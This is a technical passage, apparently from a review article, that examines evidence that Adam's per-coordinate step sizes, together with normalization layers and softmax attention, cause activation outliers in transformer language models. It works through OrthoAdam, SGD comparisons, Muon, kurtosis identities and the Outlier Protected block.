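Normalization gains are an exception because a rotation can't absorb them while they remain separate parameters. The third premise therefore fails during training, even under SGD. The gains alone can't explain the outliers of Adam-trained models, though, since He et al. also found outliers in models without gains. Biases that add to the stream rotate like any other vector, and SGD treats them equivariantly. When Muon trains the matrices, Adam usually still trains both the gains and these biases.

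Practical versions of Shampoo may depart from the equations above, for example by splitting a large matrix into blocks and running Shampoo on each one. Such a version is equivariant only to rotations within a block, so it treats the division into blocks as special, but not the individual channels inside them. Smaller blocks make this symmetry weaker. When each block is a single weight, the two inverse fourth roots together divide the gradient by the square root of the summed squared gradients, which is diagonal preconditioning again.

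An implementation may also take the direction of a step from Shampoo and its length from Adam. That length depends on the coordinates. For example, sign descent, which is Adam without its moving averages, takes a step of length 1 for the gradient $(1,0)$, but a step of length $\sqrt2$ if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. This is a milder violation of rotation equivariance, because a single number rescales the entire matrix and can't directly enlarge one channel relative to another.

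The most important exception concerns Muon. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) reports that practical Muon setups use AdamW for many parameters outside the hidden matrices, usually including the embedding matrix, the output head (the unembedding matrix) and the normalization gains. The embedding and unembedding matrices have one row per vocabulary item and one column per residual channel, so Adam's entrywise step sizes act directly on the residual channels. Muon doesn't undo the resulting asymmetry. If one channel of the embeddings grows, the matrices that read it receive larger gradients in the corresponding column, and an equivariant optimizer follows those gradients like any others. Training with such a setup is therefore only partly equivariant, and outliers in a "Muon-trained" model would not by themselves refute the argument.

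Keeping Adam there is a convention with practical reasons behind it. Lau and Su suspect that the reasons are computational, because simple Newton–Schulz iterations can be inaccurate on tall, thin, ill-conditioned vocabulary matrices. The rows of such a matrix are separate words, so rotating them into each other makes no sense, but its columns have the full rotational symmetry of the residual stream. Lau and Su propose updates that respect exactly this combination. One rescales each word's row according to its length; another orthogonalizes only along the columns:

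$$\Delta E=-\eta\,D\,(D^\top D+\epsilon I)^{-1/2},$$

where $D$ is the momentum of the embedding matrix $E$. They trained language models in the style of Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B, along with two mixture-of-experts models, and replacing AdamW on these matrices with row-based or combined updates consistently lowered the validation loss, though only modestly in the smallest. A fully equivariant treatment of the embeddings is thus possible at that scale.

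Removing AdamW isn't enough to make training independent of the coordinates. *AF-Muon* (2026) presents a Muon variant without AdamW for models that use one matrix as both embedding and output head. The variant caps how concentrated an update may be, and whenever the cap is active, the step again depends on the coordinates. The paper also proves why this is hard to avoid for a rule that handles each word's row separately. For such a rule to be independent of the coordinates, any rotation that leaves a row's gradient unchanged must also leave its update unchanged, so the update has to point along the gradient. The rule can then lengthen or shorten a row's step, but it can't limit one large coordinate separately from the rest.

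## Is Adam the cause? The experiments that isolate it

Experiments pointing to Adam as the cause of activation outliers began in 2023, when Elhage and colleagues tested other possible causes. Later comparisons replaced Adam with SGD, and Kaul and colleagues then kept Adam but changed the coordinates in which it computes its updates.

### Ruling out the architecture and the arithmetic

Elhage and colleagues first tested whether LayerNorm was the cause. In their 200-million-parameter model, they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, so it treats all directions alike. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. Outliers can therefore form without LayerNorm's per-channel gains. The experiment doesn't rule out that the gains can also cause outliers, which matters for later results.

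Rounding error was the second possible cause. Computers usually store activations in 16 or 32 bits, and adding a small number to a very large one loses the small one's last digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a network might avoid this error by keeping large and small signals in separate channels. Rotating all the trained model's matrices barely changed its loss, which gave the idea no support. But gradients also differ greatly in size, so rounding could still have mattered during training.

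Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applies the same rotation $R$ when it reads from the stream and $R^\top$ when it writes back:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+R^\top W_{\text{out}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(Rx)\big).$$

Multiplying both sides by $R$ and writing $z=Rx$ gives

$$z_{\text{new}}=z+W_{\text{out}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(z)\big),$$

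which is the ordinary transformer. In exact arithmetic, the shared rotation therefore changes nothing about training, even with Adam. It only means that the additions to the stream happen in the coordinates of $x$, while the weights act in those of $z$. If outliers protected these additions from rounding, they should appear in $x$. Instead, the kurtosis of $x$ was almost exactly 3, the value for an arbitrary basis, and the heavy tails appeared in $z$, about as strong as in the original model.

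In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write has its own random rotation, so no two matrices share coordinates. The residual stream again had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The tails were small even in the coordinates of individual blocks, and appeared mainly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a single layer contributes little and that outliers emerge when all layers work in the same basis. Both rotated models matched the baseline's loss after about a billion tokens, so a transformer can reach the same loss without axis-aligned outliers.

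The independent rotations are stronger evidence that Adam causes the outliers than a process of elimination would be. They don't change which functions the network can compute, and given equivalent starting weights, they wouldn't change the course of training under SGD, which is rotation-equivariant. They do change training under Adam, because it then sets each matrix's step sizes in coordinates unrelated to those of the other matrices. Apart from rounding, this is the only difference from the baseline, and the outliers almost disappeared.

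Elhage and colleagues were more cautious. They provisionally named Adam as the cause because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the basis, and allowed that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. They called the case against numerical precision strong but not conclusive. Rounding inside the matrix multiplications remains a possible cause in principle, since the multiplications still happen in the coordinates of the weights.

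### Replacing Adam with SGD

A more direct test is to train the same model twice and change only the optimizer. One such comparison trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories simple enough for a model of this size to learn to write coherently. One copy was trained with Adam and the other with SGD with momentum. The comparison measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3 and equals 0 in an arbitrary basis.

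The Adam-trained model's excess kurtosis rose above 100, while the SGD-trained model's stayed near 0 throughout training. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the SGD model had far more time to develop outliers. The matching loss also answers the simplest objection, that SGD models lack outliers because they have learned less. However, this evidence comes from only two very small models trained on unusually simple text.

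Kaul and colleagues made a similar comparison using a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on C4, a large collection of web text. They removed the biases, used one normalization gain for all channels, and changed the softmax in attention, so that little besides the optimizer could favour individual channels. They also included RMSProp, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradients themselves.

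| Optimizer | Training steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

SGD with momentum ended with a lower perplexity than Adam and still had a kurtosis of only 5, so slow learning can't explain the low kurtosis. The run without momentum is weaker evidence because its perplexity never got as low as Adam's.

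Kaul and colleagues attribute outliers to Adam's running averages of both the gradient and its square, but their results point mainly to the squares. SGD with momentum, which averages gradients without dividing by their size, gives a kurtosis of 5. RMSProp, which divides without averaging the gradients, gives 70, and Adam, which does both, gives 140. The division therefore seems to produce the outliers, though averaging may make them worse.

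Although the SGD and Adam runs reached equal loss, they differed in more than the optimizer. The SGD runs used eight times as much data and a peak learning rate of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for Adam. Such settings can affect outliers even when perplexity hardly changes. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a Llama-style model from 0.0006 to 0.0012, perplexity rose only from 10.0 to 10.2, but its massive activations shrank from 3,773 to 2,723. That change is much smaller than the drop in kurtosis from 140 to 5, so differences of this kind are unlikely to account for the whole effect. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also reports that SGD performs as well as Adam on a simple image-classification task, where Adam again produces larger outliers.

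A deeper limitation is that SGD has no adaptive step sizes. If models trained with SGD have no outliers, Adam's outliers could come from adapting step sizes at all, or from adapting them separately for each coordinate. Telling these apart requires an optimizer that adapts its steps as Adam does, but in a different coordinate system.

### OrthoAdam: Adam in random coordinates

Kaul and colleagues built such an optimizer and called it OrthoAdam. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each set of weights and keeps it fixed. If $\theta$ holds the weights of one matrix as a single long vector and $g_t$ is the gradient, each training step goes as follows:

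1. Rotate the gradient: $\bar g_t=Qg_t$.
2. Update Adam's two averages with the rotated gradient: $\bar m_t=\beta_1\bar m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\bar g_t$ and $\bar v_t=\beta_2\bar v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_t\odot\bar g_t$.
3. Correct both averages for having started at zero, as in Adam, and compute the step in the rotated coordinates: $\bar s_t=\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$.
4. Rotate the step back, $s_t=Q^\top\bar s_t$, and update the weights: $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta s_t$.

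When $Q$ is the identity, this update is Adam. The earlier calculation, with the gradient $(1,\,0.1)$ and axes rotated by 45 degrees, was one step of this update without the averages.

In the same 130-million-parameter setup, kurtosis was 3.0 with OrthoAdam and 140 with Adam. Both runs used 40,000 steps and the same peak learning rate, and their perplexity was almost the same (26.8 for OrthoAdam and 26.6 for Adam). This is the cleanest comparison because OrthoAdam, unlike SGD, keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes and speed. In this setup, then, outliers depend on the coordinates in which Adam adapts its step sizes.

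OrthoAdam still has a preferred basis. If we write the weights as $\psi=Q\theta$, the gradient with respect to $\psi$ is $Qg_t$, so OrthoAdam is Adam applied to $\psi$. Its preferred basis is the coordinates of $\psi$, each of which is a random mixture of the original weights. Because every weight matrix has its own $Q$, the matrices no longer favour the same axes in the residual stream. OrthoAdam's rotations have the same effect as those in the independently rotated model of Elhage and colleagues, but they are in the optimizer and leave the network unchanged. The outliers nearly vanished in both experiments.

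Activations can remain large even when no channel stands out. In Kaul and colleagues' 350-million-parameter models, the largest activation after the first token averaged 3,801 over the layers with Adam and ordinary softmax. With OrthoAdam and the changed softmax, it averaged 333, and the kurtosis was 3.1, close to a Gaussian's 3. For roughly Gaussian coordinates, the largest value is about 3.4 times the typical one in a single vector of 1,024 channels, and under 5 times across a few hundred such vectors. A maximum of 333 thus implies typical coordinates of about 70 to 100 and vector lengths of about 2,200 to 3,100. With Adam, a vector containing 3,801 must have a length of at least 3,801, so much of the fall in the largest activation could come from spreading the same length over more channels.

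At 1.4 billion parameters, the same estimate gives a length of about 1,200 to 1,700 with both changes and at least 7,051 without them, so the vectors seem to have become much shorter there as well. These figures are rough and don't show whether the remaining length lies in one direction or many.

OrthoAdam and the changed softmax together do slightly better than the original setup, so Kaul and colleagues' report of no performance penalty holds for the combination. OrthoAdam alone usually does slightly worse: perplexity rises from 31.9 to 32.4 at 60 million parameters and from 22.9 to 23.1 at 130 million.

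Other researchers found larger penalties for running Adam in random coordinates, but their rotations mixed weights from the whole network. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that such a rotation slowed GPT-2 training by 16%, while rotating only among the weights leading into the same neuron did not significantly hurt training. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* also reports clearly worse training when a rotation mixes all of GPT-2's parameters. OrthoAdam rotates each matrix separately, so a small penalty is plausible. Adam thus benefits from some features of the standard coordinates, but apparently not much from the ones that allow outlier channels.

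### Outlier channels and first-token outliers need different cures

Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with a changed softmax because they were treating two problems. Their replacement for the ordinary softmax, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator, so that a head's attention weights no longer have to sum to one:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i)=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If all the scores $x_j$ are strongly negative, the weights are close to zero and the head outputs almost nothing. The added 1 acts like an extra token that always has a score of 0 and contributes no information.

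The 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, this time trained for 320,000 steps, show the effect of each change separately. The last column shows how often a token in a given head attends most to the first token.

| Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token attended most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 2% |
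| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 2% |

The outlier channels appear in tokens after the first. For these tokens, softmax-1 alone doesn't reduce kurtosis, while OrthoAdam reduces it sharply. Attention to the first token depends almost entirely on the softmax.

The first token's kurtosis stays high unless both the optimizer and the softmax change. With Adam and softmax-1, it drops to 175, not far above the other tokens' 144, which suggests that the first token lost its massive activations but kept the ordinary outlier channels. OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax removes most of the other tokens' outliers, but it doesn't remove the first token's massive activations. That token's largest activation still averages 4,285, down from 7,018.

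This is also a problem for the symmetry argument. These models have no biases and only one gain per normalization layer, and OrthoAdam chooses its coordinates at random. A massive activation should therefore point in a random direction and have a kurtosis near 3, however large it is. A kurtosis of 446 means it still lies along individual channels, so some part of training must still depend on the original coordinates. Rotating only one side of each matrix could cause this, as it could in SOAP.

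The two fixes are also less clearly separate in the Llama-style model. With ordinary softmax, the kurtosis of later tokens was 169.5 with OrthoAdam and 170.0 with Adam, and the two runs were almost identical on every other measure. With softmax-1, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 181 to 6.9. OrthoAdam helped in this architecture only when combined with softmax-1, so the claim that the two problems are unrelated rests mainly on GPT-2.

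*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) adds evidence that massive activations depend on the optimizer as well as attention. Replacing Adam with SGD removed the unusually large residual vectors but not the attention sinks. Replacing softmax with a ReLU-based attention also removed those vectors. The measurements used the vectors' length, which rotation doesn't change, so the large vectors had disappeared rather than turned away from the axes. OrthoAdam, which leaves large first-token activations in place, still adapts its step sizes. Massive activations might therefore depend on adaptive steps in general, while outlier channels depend on the coordinates in which the steps adapt, but no run tests this directly.

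Attention sinks seem to come from the architecture. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink somewhere in the network to solve tasks in which the model gives a fixed default output until a trigger appears in the text. A model that solves such a task will therefore have a sink whichever optimizer trained it.

Kaul and colleagues also tested how their two changes affect quantization. In their coarsest 8-bit test, they scaled each block of numbers by its largest absolute value before rounding, so one outlier could leave few distinct levels for the rest of the block. At 1.4 billion parameters, this raised the standard model's perplexity from 13.4 to 45.1, but raised that of the model with both changes only from 13.3 to 13.5. With a separate scale for each channel, the standard model's perplexity rose only to 13.7, so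 much of the advantage depends on coarse quantization.

Rounding only the weights, to 4 bits, widened the gap further. The standard model's perplexity rose to 3,578, and the changed model's to 13.6. The activations stay at full precision in this test, so the benefit has to come from weights that tolerate rounding better. The difference was much smaller in the Llama-style model, at 21.5 for the standard version and 19.7 for the changed one. All these comparisons change the softmax and the optimizer together, so we can't tell from them how much OrthoAdam contributes by itself.

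### What "Adam causes outliers" can mean

Outliers can appear without Adam, and training with Adam does not always produce them, so the claim that Adam causes outliers needs qualifying.

RMSProp produces outliers too, so they don't require Adam in particular. They may not even require adaptive step sizes aligned with the residual channels. When Kaul and colleagues gave the normalization layers a separate gain for each channel, OrthoAdam no longer helped much, even with softmax-1:

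| Normalization | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, one shared gain | 140 | 3 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per channel | 230 | 381 |
| LayerNorm | 245 | 188 |

Adam produces outliers without per-channel gains, and models with such gains have outliers under OrthoAdam. Either source of asymmetry may therefore be enough to cause outliers. The LayerNorm experiment by Elhage and colleagues removed the gains but left Adam's preference for the axes, so it can't rule out the gains as a cause. If either source is enough, removing only one leaves the outliers in place, and testing each this way could wrongly rule out both.

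The ablation gives a single kurtosis for each model, which may mostly reflect the first token. For OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax, it reports 323, much closer to the longer run's first-token value of 446 than to its value of 20 for other tokens. Per-channel gains might therefore restore only first-token outliers. The SGD runs don't settle the question, because they all used a single shared gain. Llama models and most of their relatives have one gain per channel, so this ablation gives little reason to expect that changing the optimizer alone will remove their outliers.

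Adam alone is also not enough to produce large outliers. The independently rotated model was trained with ordinary Adam but developed only slight tails, because its layers shared no coordinates. Severity also varies among standard models trained with Adam. In the ablation, kurtosis was 392 with rotary position encodings (which mark word order by rotating queries and keys) and 264 with ordinary learned ones. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also cites Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that outlier dimensions depend on pretraining conditions and are not an inevitable result of model size.

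*S²D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) calls outliers an artifact of AdamW, but its own evidence links them only to longer pretraining. Outliers grow from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three image encoders with increasing amounts of pretraining. All three were trained with AdamW, so the comparison can't show what another optimizer would have done with the same data.

A better test would keep Adam and gradually reduce the differences in step size between coordinates. Singh did this for a problem in which the optimizer has to recover a hidden matrix from incomplete measurements, moving from a separate step size for each parameter, as in Adam, to one shared by all. The error fell steadily from 0.57 to 0.20 as the step sizes became more equal. Singh didn't measure outliers, but the same procedure in a transformer, with kurtosis as the outcome, would separate the effect of adaptive step sizes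 from that of per-coordinate ones without adding random rotations.

The experiments also don't cover larger models. The direct comparisons with SGD stop at 130 million parameters, and those with OrthoAdam stop at 1.4 billion, with a model trained on 79 billion tokens. Dettmers and colleagues saw outliers spread to every layer only at about 6.7 billion parameters. Comparing Adam with SGD at that size would take a lot of compute, since SGD needed 8 to 16 times as many steps as Adam even in small models. The symmetry argument doesn't depend on size, which is a reason to expect the same result in larger models, but other causes could become important there.

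For an ordinary pretrained model, there is indirect evidence from *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. It examines Pythia-410m, an openly released language model, and the weights $w$ that write to one of its large channels. If $g_w$ is their gradient, the relative growth that the gradient alone would cause is

$$G=-\frac{\langle w,g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The weights grow if $G$ exceeds the weight-decay coefficient, here 0.01, and shrink otherwise. For the large channels, $G$ was about 0.0001 when computed from the raw gradients. It rose above 0.01 when the calculation included Adam's division by the typical gradient size, while $G$ for randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. Adam's scaling therefore keeps the large channels from shrinking, since the raw gradients alone would be about a hundred times too weak.

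Which channels become largest depends on chance. Three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their random seed had none of their three largest channels in common. This is consistent with an optimizer that favours the axes as a group but no particular axis. However, $G$ was measured in a model that already had large channels, so the measurement is better evidence of how they persist than of how they first arise.

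## How step sizes and normalization layers make outliers grow

The measurements on Pythia-410m concern channels that were already large. He and colleagues studied the earlier stage, when channels of ordinary size start to diverge in magnitude. They attribute this divergence to large steps that Adam scales separately for each parameter and to the normalization layers of the Pre-Norm transformer.

In most of their experiments, they trained Pre-Norm transformers with 130 million parameters (six layers, a width of 768) on computer code. They repeated the main comparisons with 1.2-billion-parameter models on books and web text, and with 7-billion-parameter models on web text. The default optimizer is AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$. They tracked channel kurtosis throughout training because it can peak midway and fall again.

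### Learning rate, ε and SGD

Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis in the 130-million-parameter models without slowing training. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0006 did the same at 1.2 billion parameters.

The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator, $\sqrt{\hat S_t}+\epsilon$, controls how strongly Adam evens out step sizes across weights. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-7}$. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, Adam moves them by 1.00 and 0.91 times the learning rate, almost equally far despite the thousandfold difference in their gradients. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, it moves them by 0.91 and 0.01 times the learning rate. Weights whose gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$ move in proportion to their gradients, as they would under SGD.

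In the small models, each increase in $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ lowered kurtosis, and values below $3\times10^{-4}$ did not noticeably affect training speed. Changes below $10^{-6}$ made little difference. At 7 billion parameters, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ brought peak kurtosis under 10, compared with over 600 for the default, but training became markedly slower. This may be because individual gradients tend to be smaller in larger models, so the same $\epsilon$ shrinks the updates to more of the weights.

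The size of the effect varies a lot. In 125-million-parameter OPT models, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered the average kurtosis of the Pre-Norm version only from 61 to 44. A larger $\epsilon$ also shortens Adam's steps overall, so the effect in these runs may come partly from an effectively lower learning rate rather than from weaker adaptation.

SGD does not adapt its step sizes, but it needs many more steps than Adam to train language models. He and colleagues therefore compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where both learn at a similar speed. Their 15-million-parameter network was a stack of feed-forward blocks on a residual stream, with no attention. With Pre-Norm layers, Adam's kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers, while SGD's fell during training. Removing the normalization layers lowered kurtosis under both optimizers,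 and Adam's was always higher than SGD's.

Outliers therefore don't require attention or text. But the data still matter, because the outliers appeared only after the researchers whitened the images, which removes the correlations between input values.

### Similar tokens and large channels

To explain why some layers develop much larger outliers than others, He and colleagues relate channel kurtosis to how similarly a layer represents different tokens. The study of these similarities is called signal propagation. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, every token has the same representation, so later layers can't distinguish between tokens.

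Take the table of activations $X$, with $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ channels as columns, and rescale it so that the mean square of its entries is 1. This doesn't change the kurtosis. The matrix $X^\top X$ contains the inner products between channels, and its diagonal entries are $n s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is again the RMS size of channel $j$. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner products between tokens. Since a trace doesn't change when its factors rotate cyclically,

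$$\mathrm{Tr}(X^\top X\,X^\top X)=\mathrm{Tr}(XX^\top\,XX^\top),$$

and the squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum. On the left, the diagonal contributes $n^2\sum_j s_j^4=n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)$. Dividing everything by $n^2d$ gives

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2}_{\text{correlations between channels}}=\;d\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}c_{\alpha\beta}^2,\qquad c_{\alpha\beta}=\frac{\langle x_\alpha,x_\beta\rangle}{d}.$$

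If all token vectors are equally long, $c_{\alpha\beta}$ is the cosine similarity of tokens $\alpha$ and $\beta$. More similar tokens make the right-hand side larger, so at least one term on the left has to grow, which creates pressure towards outliers.

An increase in the right-hand side doesn't have to produce outliers, because the correlations between channels can account for all of it. Suppose every token has the same vector, so that the right-hand side equals $d$. If that vector lies along one axis, the kurtosis is $d$ and the correlation term is zero. If it has equal entries in all channels, the kurtosis is 1 and the correlation term is $d-1$. For a random direction, the kurtosis is about 3.

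He et al. prove that for Gaussian activations with independent channels and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two tokens, the expected kurtosis is close to $1+2\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.8 gives only about 2.3, so kurtosis far above that has to come from alignment with the axes.

Extreme outliers do require a large average squared inner product, because the correlation term in the identity can't be negative and kurtosis therefore can't exceed the right-hand side. In the paper's 1.2-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model, the layer with the largest outliers had a peak kurtosis above 1,000 and an average correlation between tokens that peaked above 0.8. The two rose and fell together during training. At this model's width of 2,048, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires a root-mean-square $c_{\alpha\beta}$ of at least 0.7, so the match partly follows from the identity and doesn't show that similarity came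 first.

Interventions are better evidence. Multiplying each block's output by a small trainable factor, initially 0.1, made the tokens less similar and cut peak kurtosis by an order of magnitude, but raised perplexity by 0.2. In a model without normalization layers in its blocks, adding one LayerNorm before the unembedding raised both token similarity and kurtosis, but only in the last few blocks before it. These changes also affect other things, but the local effect of the added LayerNorm is unlikely to be a coincidence.

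Attention is one source of similar representations. If every token attends only to the first one, all tokens receive the same attention output. Repeated words in ordinary text also make representations more similar. In *µnit Scaling*, a paper on a method for training in 8-bit precision, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured high correlations between the vectors that attention averages and attributed them to repeated tokens.

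Outliers can also be the cause of compressed representations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the feed-forward output that creates the massive activation at the first token of LLaMA3 8B. The entropy of the representations, which is low when one direction dominates them, then stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In the original model, one direction dominated because of a single very long vector, not because many tokens had become alike, but both enlarge the right-hand side of the identity.

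The models that He and colleagues trained with SOAP and with AdaFactor in Shampoo's eigenbasis show the argument's limits most clearly. These models had more similar tokens than the Adam and AdaFactor models but lower kurtosis, because correlations between channels made up nearly the whole sum. Similarity between tokens thus limits how large axis-aligned outliers can become, and the optimizer affects how close they come to that limit.

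### What one training step does to kurtosis

He and colleagues also split the change in kurtosis at each training step into powers of the learning rate. Write $a_j=s_j^2$ for the mean square of channel $j$, so that kurtosis is $m_4/m_2^2$ with $m_4=\frac1d\sum_ja_j^2$ and $m_2=\frac1d\sum_ja_j$. A training step changes the activations from $X$ to $X+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ to leading order. The mean square then becomes $a_j+p_j+q_j$, with

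$$p_j=\frac2n\sum_\alpha X_{\alpha j}\Delta_{\alpha j},\qquad q_j=\frac1n\sum_\alpha\Delta_{\alpha j}^2.$$

The first correction is of order $\eta$ and the second of order $\eta^2$. Squaring and averaging over channels gives the change in $m_4$:

$$\frac1d\sum_j\Big[\underbrace{2a_jp_j}_{\eta}+\underbrace{p_j^2+2a_jq_j}_{\eta^2}+\underbrace{2p_jq_j}_{\eta^3}+\underbrace{q_j^2}_{\eta^4}\Big].$$

The linear term can have either sign, but the quadratic term is never negative and falls faster with the learning rate. Cutting $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.0003 shrinks the linear term to 30% of its size and the quadratic term to 9%, which would explain why a modest cut can reduce outliers without much effect on learning.

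In a 130-million-parameter Pre-Norm model, the quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in $m_4$, and the cubic and quartic terms were much smaller. A lower learning rate, a larger $\epsilon$ and SOAP each reduced the quadratic term. He et al. interpret this as a common mechanism behind their optimizer findings, in which large adaptive steps add to the fourth moment through terms that would vanish if the steps were infinitesimally small.

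A serious weakness of this result is that the models were trained without momentum. With Adam's usual $\beta_1=0.9$, the linear term dominated. He and colleagues explain that momentum mixes the contributions of different steps. Each new update then partly repeats earlier ones, whose effects are already in $X$, so the product of old and new updates counts as part of the linear term. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the split between linear and quadratic growth depends partly on how the analysis assigns contributions to each term.

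Kurtosis can fall even when the quadratic term is positive, because $m_2$ grows too. If $p_j$ were zero and every channel received the same $q_j$, the channels would become more equal in relative terms and kurtosis would fall. Growth has to be concentrated in a few channels to produce outliers. The expansion holds for any optimizer, so it doesn't explain why Adam concentrates growth.

### A transformer block without normalization layers

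He and colleagues extended the normalization test of Elhage and colleagues to LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Simple RMSNorm, and also to LayerNorm and RMSNorm placed after each block instead of before it. Every version developed outliers. In the layer they highlight, Simple RMSNorm, which has no trainable gains, had the highest kurtosis of all. (They put the rise since initialization at over four orders of magnitude, which the measure doesn't allow at this width, where it runs from 1 to 768.)

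Swapping one normalization layer for another can't show what normalization itself does, however. The harder test is to remove it, and without it transformers tend to train slowly or become unstable. He and colleagues therefore designed the Outlier Protected (OP) block, which replaces its benefits by other means:

$$\hat X=X+\beta\,\mathrm{Attention}(X),\qquad X_{\text{new}}=\hat X+\beta\,\mathrm{FeedForward}(\alpha\hat X).$$

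The factor $\beta$ is below 1 and is smaller in deeper networks, which keeps the blocks' outputs from dominating the stream. The optional factor $\alpha$ keeps the inputs of the nonlinearity at a normal size. QK-Norm normalizes the queries and keys before they are multiplied, so attention scores can't grow so large that every token attends to just one other token. The OP block thus still uses normalization, but it doesn't normalize the vector it reads from the stream.

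At 1.2 billion parameters, the OP and Pre-Norm models both reached a perplexity of 13.9 on books. At 7 billion, their losses also matched, but kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 in the Pre-Norm model and stayed below 10 in the OP model. Both used AdamW. The 7-billion-parameter runs used only 6 billion tokens, whereas Narayan and colleagues used 140 billion for a model of that size. In a longer pair of runs, with 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, kurtosis still differed by at least a factor of ten.

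The name of the block and the summary "removing normalization removes outliers" give too much credit to one of the changes. He and colleagues went from the standard block to the OP block in stages and recorded peak values at the second block of a 130-million-parameter model, over three seeds:

| Version | Peak kurtosis | Peak token similarity (RMS) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pre-Norm with RMSNorm | 132 ± 21 | 0.72 |
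| Same, with block outputs scaled down | 46 ± 14 | 0.47 |
| Same, with QK-Norm added | 13 ± 10 | 0.24 |
| OP block | 4.3 ± 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Scaled outputs, one RMSNorm before queries and keys only | 64 ± 50 | 0.37 |

Kurtosis fell from 132 to 13 with all the standard normalization layers still in place. Removing those layers then lowered it to about 4, a drop within the spread between seeds. The model in the last row had large outliers even though it had no normalization before the feed-forward block or the attention values. For peak kurtosis, controlling attention scores and block outputs seems to matter at least as much as removing the standard layers.

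### Do outliers need both Pre-Norm and Adam?

He et al. suggest that the extreme outliers in language models come from an interaction between Pre-Norm layers and diagonal preconditioning. The most direct evidence is from their 125-million-parameter OPT models, where average kurtosis was 61.4 with Pre-Norm and AdamW, 5.1 with Pre-Norm and SOAP, 12.0 with the OP block and AdamW, and 1.2 with the OP block and SOAP.

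Switching to SOAP divided kurtosis by 12 in one architecture and by 10 in the other. The effects of optimizer and architecture therefore seem to multiply, with each changing kurtosis by about the same factor regardless of the other. Kurtosis becomes very high only when both causes are present, so changing either one is enough to avoid it.

Combining AdamW with Pre-Norm layers doesn't always produce large outliers. When He and colleagues trained a Pre-Norm vision transformer with AdamW on ImageNet, its average kurtosis peaked at only about 20, then dropped sharply and ended below that of the OP version. The model had about as many parameters as their small language models, so the task or the data must matter too.

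The OPT result also conflicts with the ablation by Kaul and colleagues, where OrthoAdam left a kurtosis of 188 in a model with LayerNorm. The OPT models also use LayerNorm with a gain for each channel, yet SOAP reduced their kurtosis to 5.1. The two groups measured kurtosis differently, but massive activations at the first token would normally raise both measures. It is an open question whether the gap arises because SOAP learns its rotations while OrthoAdam uses random ones.

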